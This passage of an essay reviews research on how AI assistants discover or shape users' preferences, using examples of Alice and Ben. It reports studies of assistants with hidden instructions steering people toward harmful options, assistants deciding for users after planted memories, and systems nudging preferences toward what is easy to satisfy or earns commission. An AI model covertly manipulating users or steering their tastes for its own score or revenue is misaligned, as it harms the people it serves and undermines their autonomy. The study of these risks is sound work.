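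It is harder to get Alice's consent if the assistant decides for her without making that obvious. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested this with 20 scenarios in which an assistant should leave the choice to the user. Two judges checked whether each answer told the user which option to take without laying out the trade-off. With a neutral memory of the user, the assistants did this in at most 3% of answers. After the researchers planted a preference in the memory, the rate rose to 95% for DeepSeek, 80% for Gemini and 38% for GLM, while two other models stayed at 5% or below. An assistant with this fault could hinder Alice's exploration, because once it had stored that she prefers tomato soup, it might stop mentioning other soups.

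### Suggestion and manipulation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that is hidden from them. An assistant that tells Ben "you might like this, and here is why" is not manipulating him in this sense if it gives its real reason.

People may not be able to tell whether an assistant is helping them discover what they want or manipulating them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions to discuss with an AI assistant. Some of the assistants had hidden instructions to promote a harmful option. In decisions about emotional problems, people moved to a harmful option in 42% of cases with such an assistant and 13% with a neutral one. For financial decisions, the rates were about 60% and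 roughly a third. More than 85% of the people who talked to the basic manipulative assistant still called it helpful, so an assistant's popularity is poor evidence that it is helping people find out what they want.

People don't always follow advice when they have something at stake. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 participants in which decision-makers chose how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT or another person. Neither kind of conversation changed how they divided the money. Unlike the manipulative assistants, these advisers were not meant to push a harmful choice, and participants knew whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

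*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) would let a system influence people if it helps them pursue their own goals, does so openly, and lets them refuse once they understand what it is suggesting. The first condition is hard to apply to an undiscovered preference. If asked for his goal, Ben will say bread. An assistant could claim to serve a deeper goal that he hasn't discovered yet, but it could claim the same about almost anything it tried to sell him. The other two conditions are easier to check because nobody has to know his true tastes.

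### Revealing a taste or creating one

Even an honest assistant may change the tastes it is trying to reveal. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. The trial shifted preferences towards the assigned partner in both groups, including among people who had at first wanted the other one.

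This looks like discovery. People who had wanted to talk to a human found the AI more supportive than they had predicted, and five minutes is very little time to acquire a taste. In a second study, done in collaboration with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT daily for 28 days. Their preferences moved from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. This result is harder to interpret, because they may have discovered something about themselves or they may have formed a habit. The human in the short experiments was also a stranger, so the participants did not discover whether they would rather talk to an AI than to a friend.

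The short experiments also suggest that a trial is more informative when the person consents to it. People rated the AI clearly above a human only if they had chosen the AI, although its replies were equally empathetic for those who hadn't. Perhaps those who chose it already knew their tastes. But if people enjoy an experience more when they have chosen it, an assistant that imposes a trial will make the option look worse than it is.

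Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think it is a mistake to search for fixed preferences. They argue that people form preferences through interaction, so an assistant can't avoid influencing them, and designers should govern that influence. They want people to be protected against manipulation and to endorse changes in their preferences on reflection. This avoids having to decide whether Alice discovered a taste for celeriac or acquired it. But somebody still has to decide whether to rely on Alice's judgment before or after the change. If the assistant asks her afterwards, it has already influenced her answer, and if it asks beforehand, she may reject a change that she would later be glad of. The two answers will usually agree about soup but may differ about parenthood, and an assistant has no neutral way to choose between them.

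### When the assistant has interests of its own

In the assistive bandit, the assistant's only goal is to benefit the person. A commercial assistant may also earn money from what the person tries. Suppose a fruit seller pays the assistant's provider the equivalent of 2 units whenever Ben tries the fruit. Ben would lose about 1.5 units on average, but an assistant that weighted both amounts equally would still recommend the trial. It would recommend any trial where the user's average loss was smaller than the commission.

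An assistant can have an incentive to steer a user's preferences even if it earns no commission. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes earlier work on recommender systems that gain an incentive to move people's preferences towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. If a system's score depends on how satisfied Alice is, teaching her to love a cheap and plentiful soup may raise the score more than finding the soup she would like best. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system's own aims turn into the user's apparent wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. It also says that evidence on how persuasive such systems will become is limited, and that studies of personalised messages have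 found small effects or none.

Disclosure helps, because Ben can discount the advice if he knows about the payment. Designers can also change what the assistant is paid for. If the seller paid only when Ben chose the fruit again, unprompted and with bread on offer, the assistant would have less reason to push fruits he was likely to dislike, though it would still have a reason to get him into the habit of buying one.
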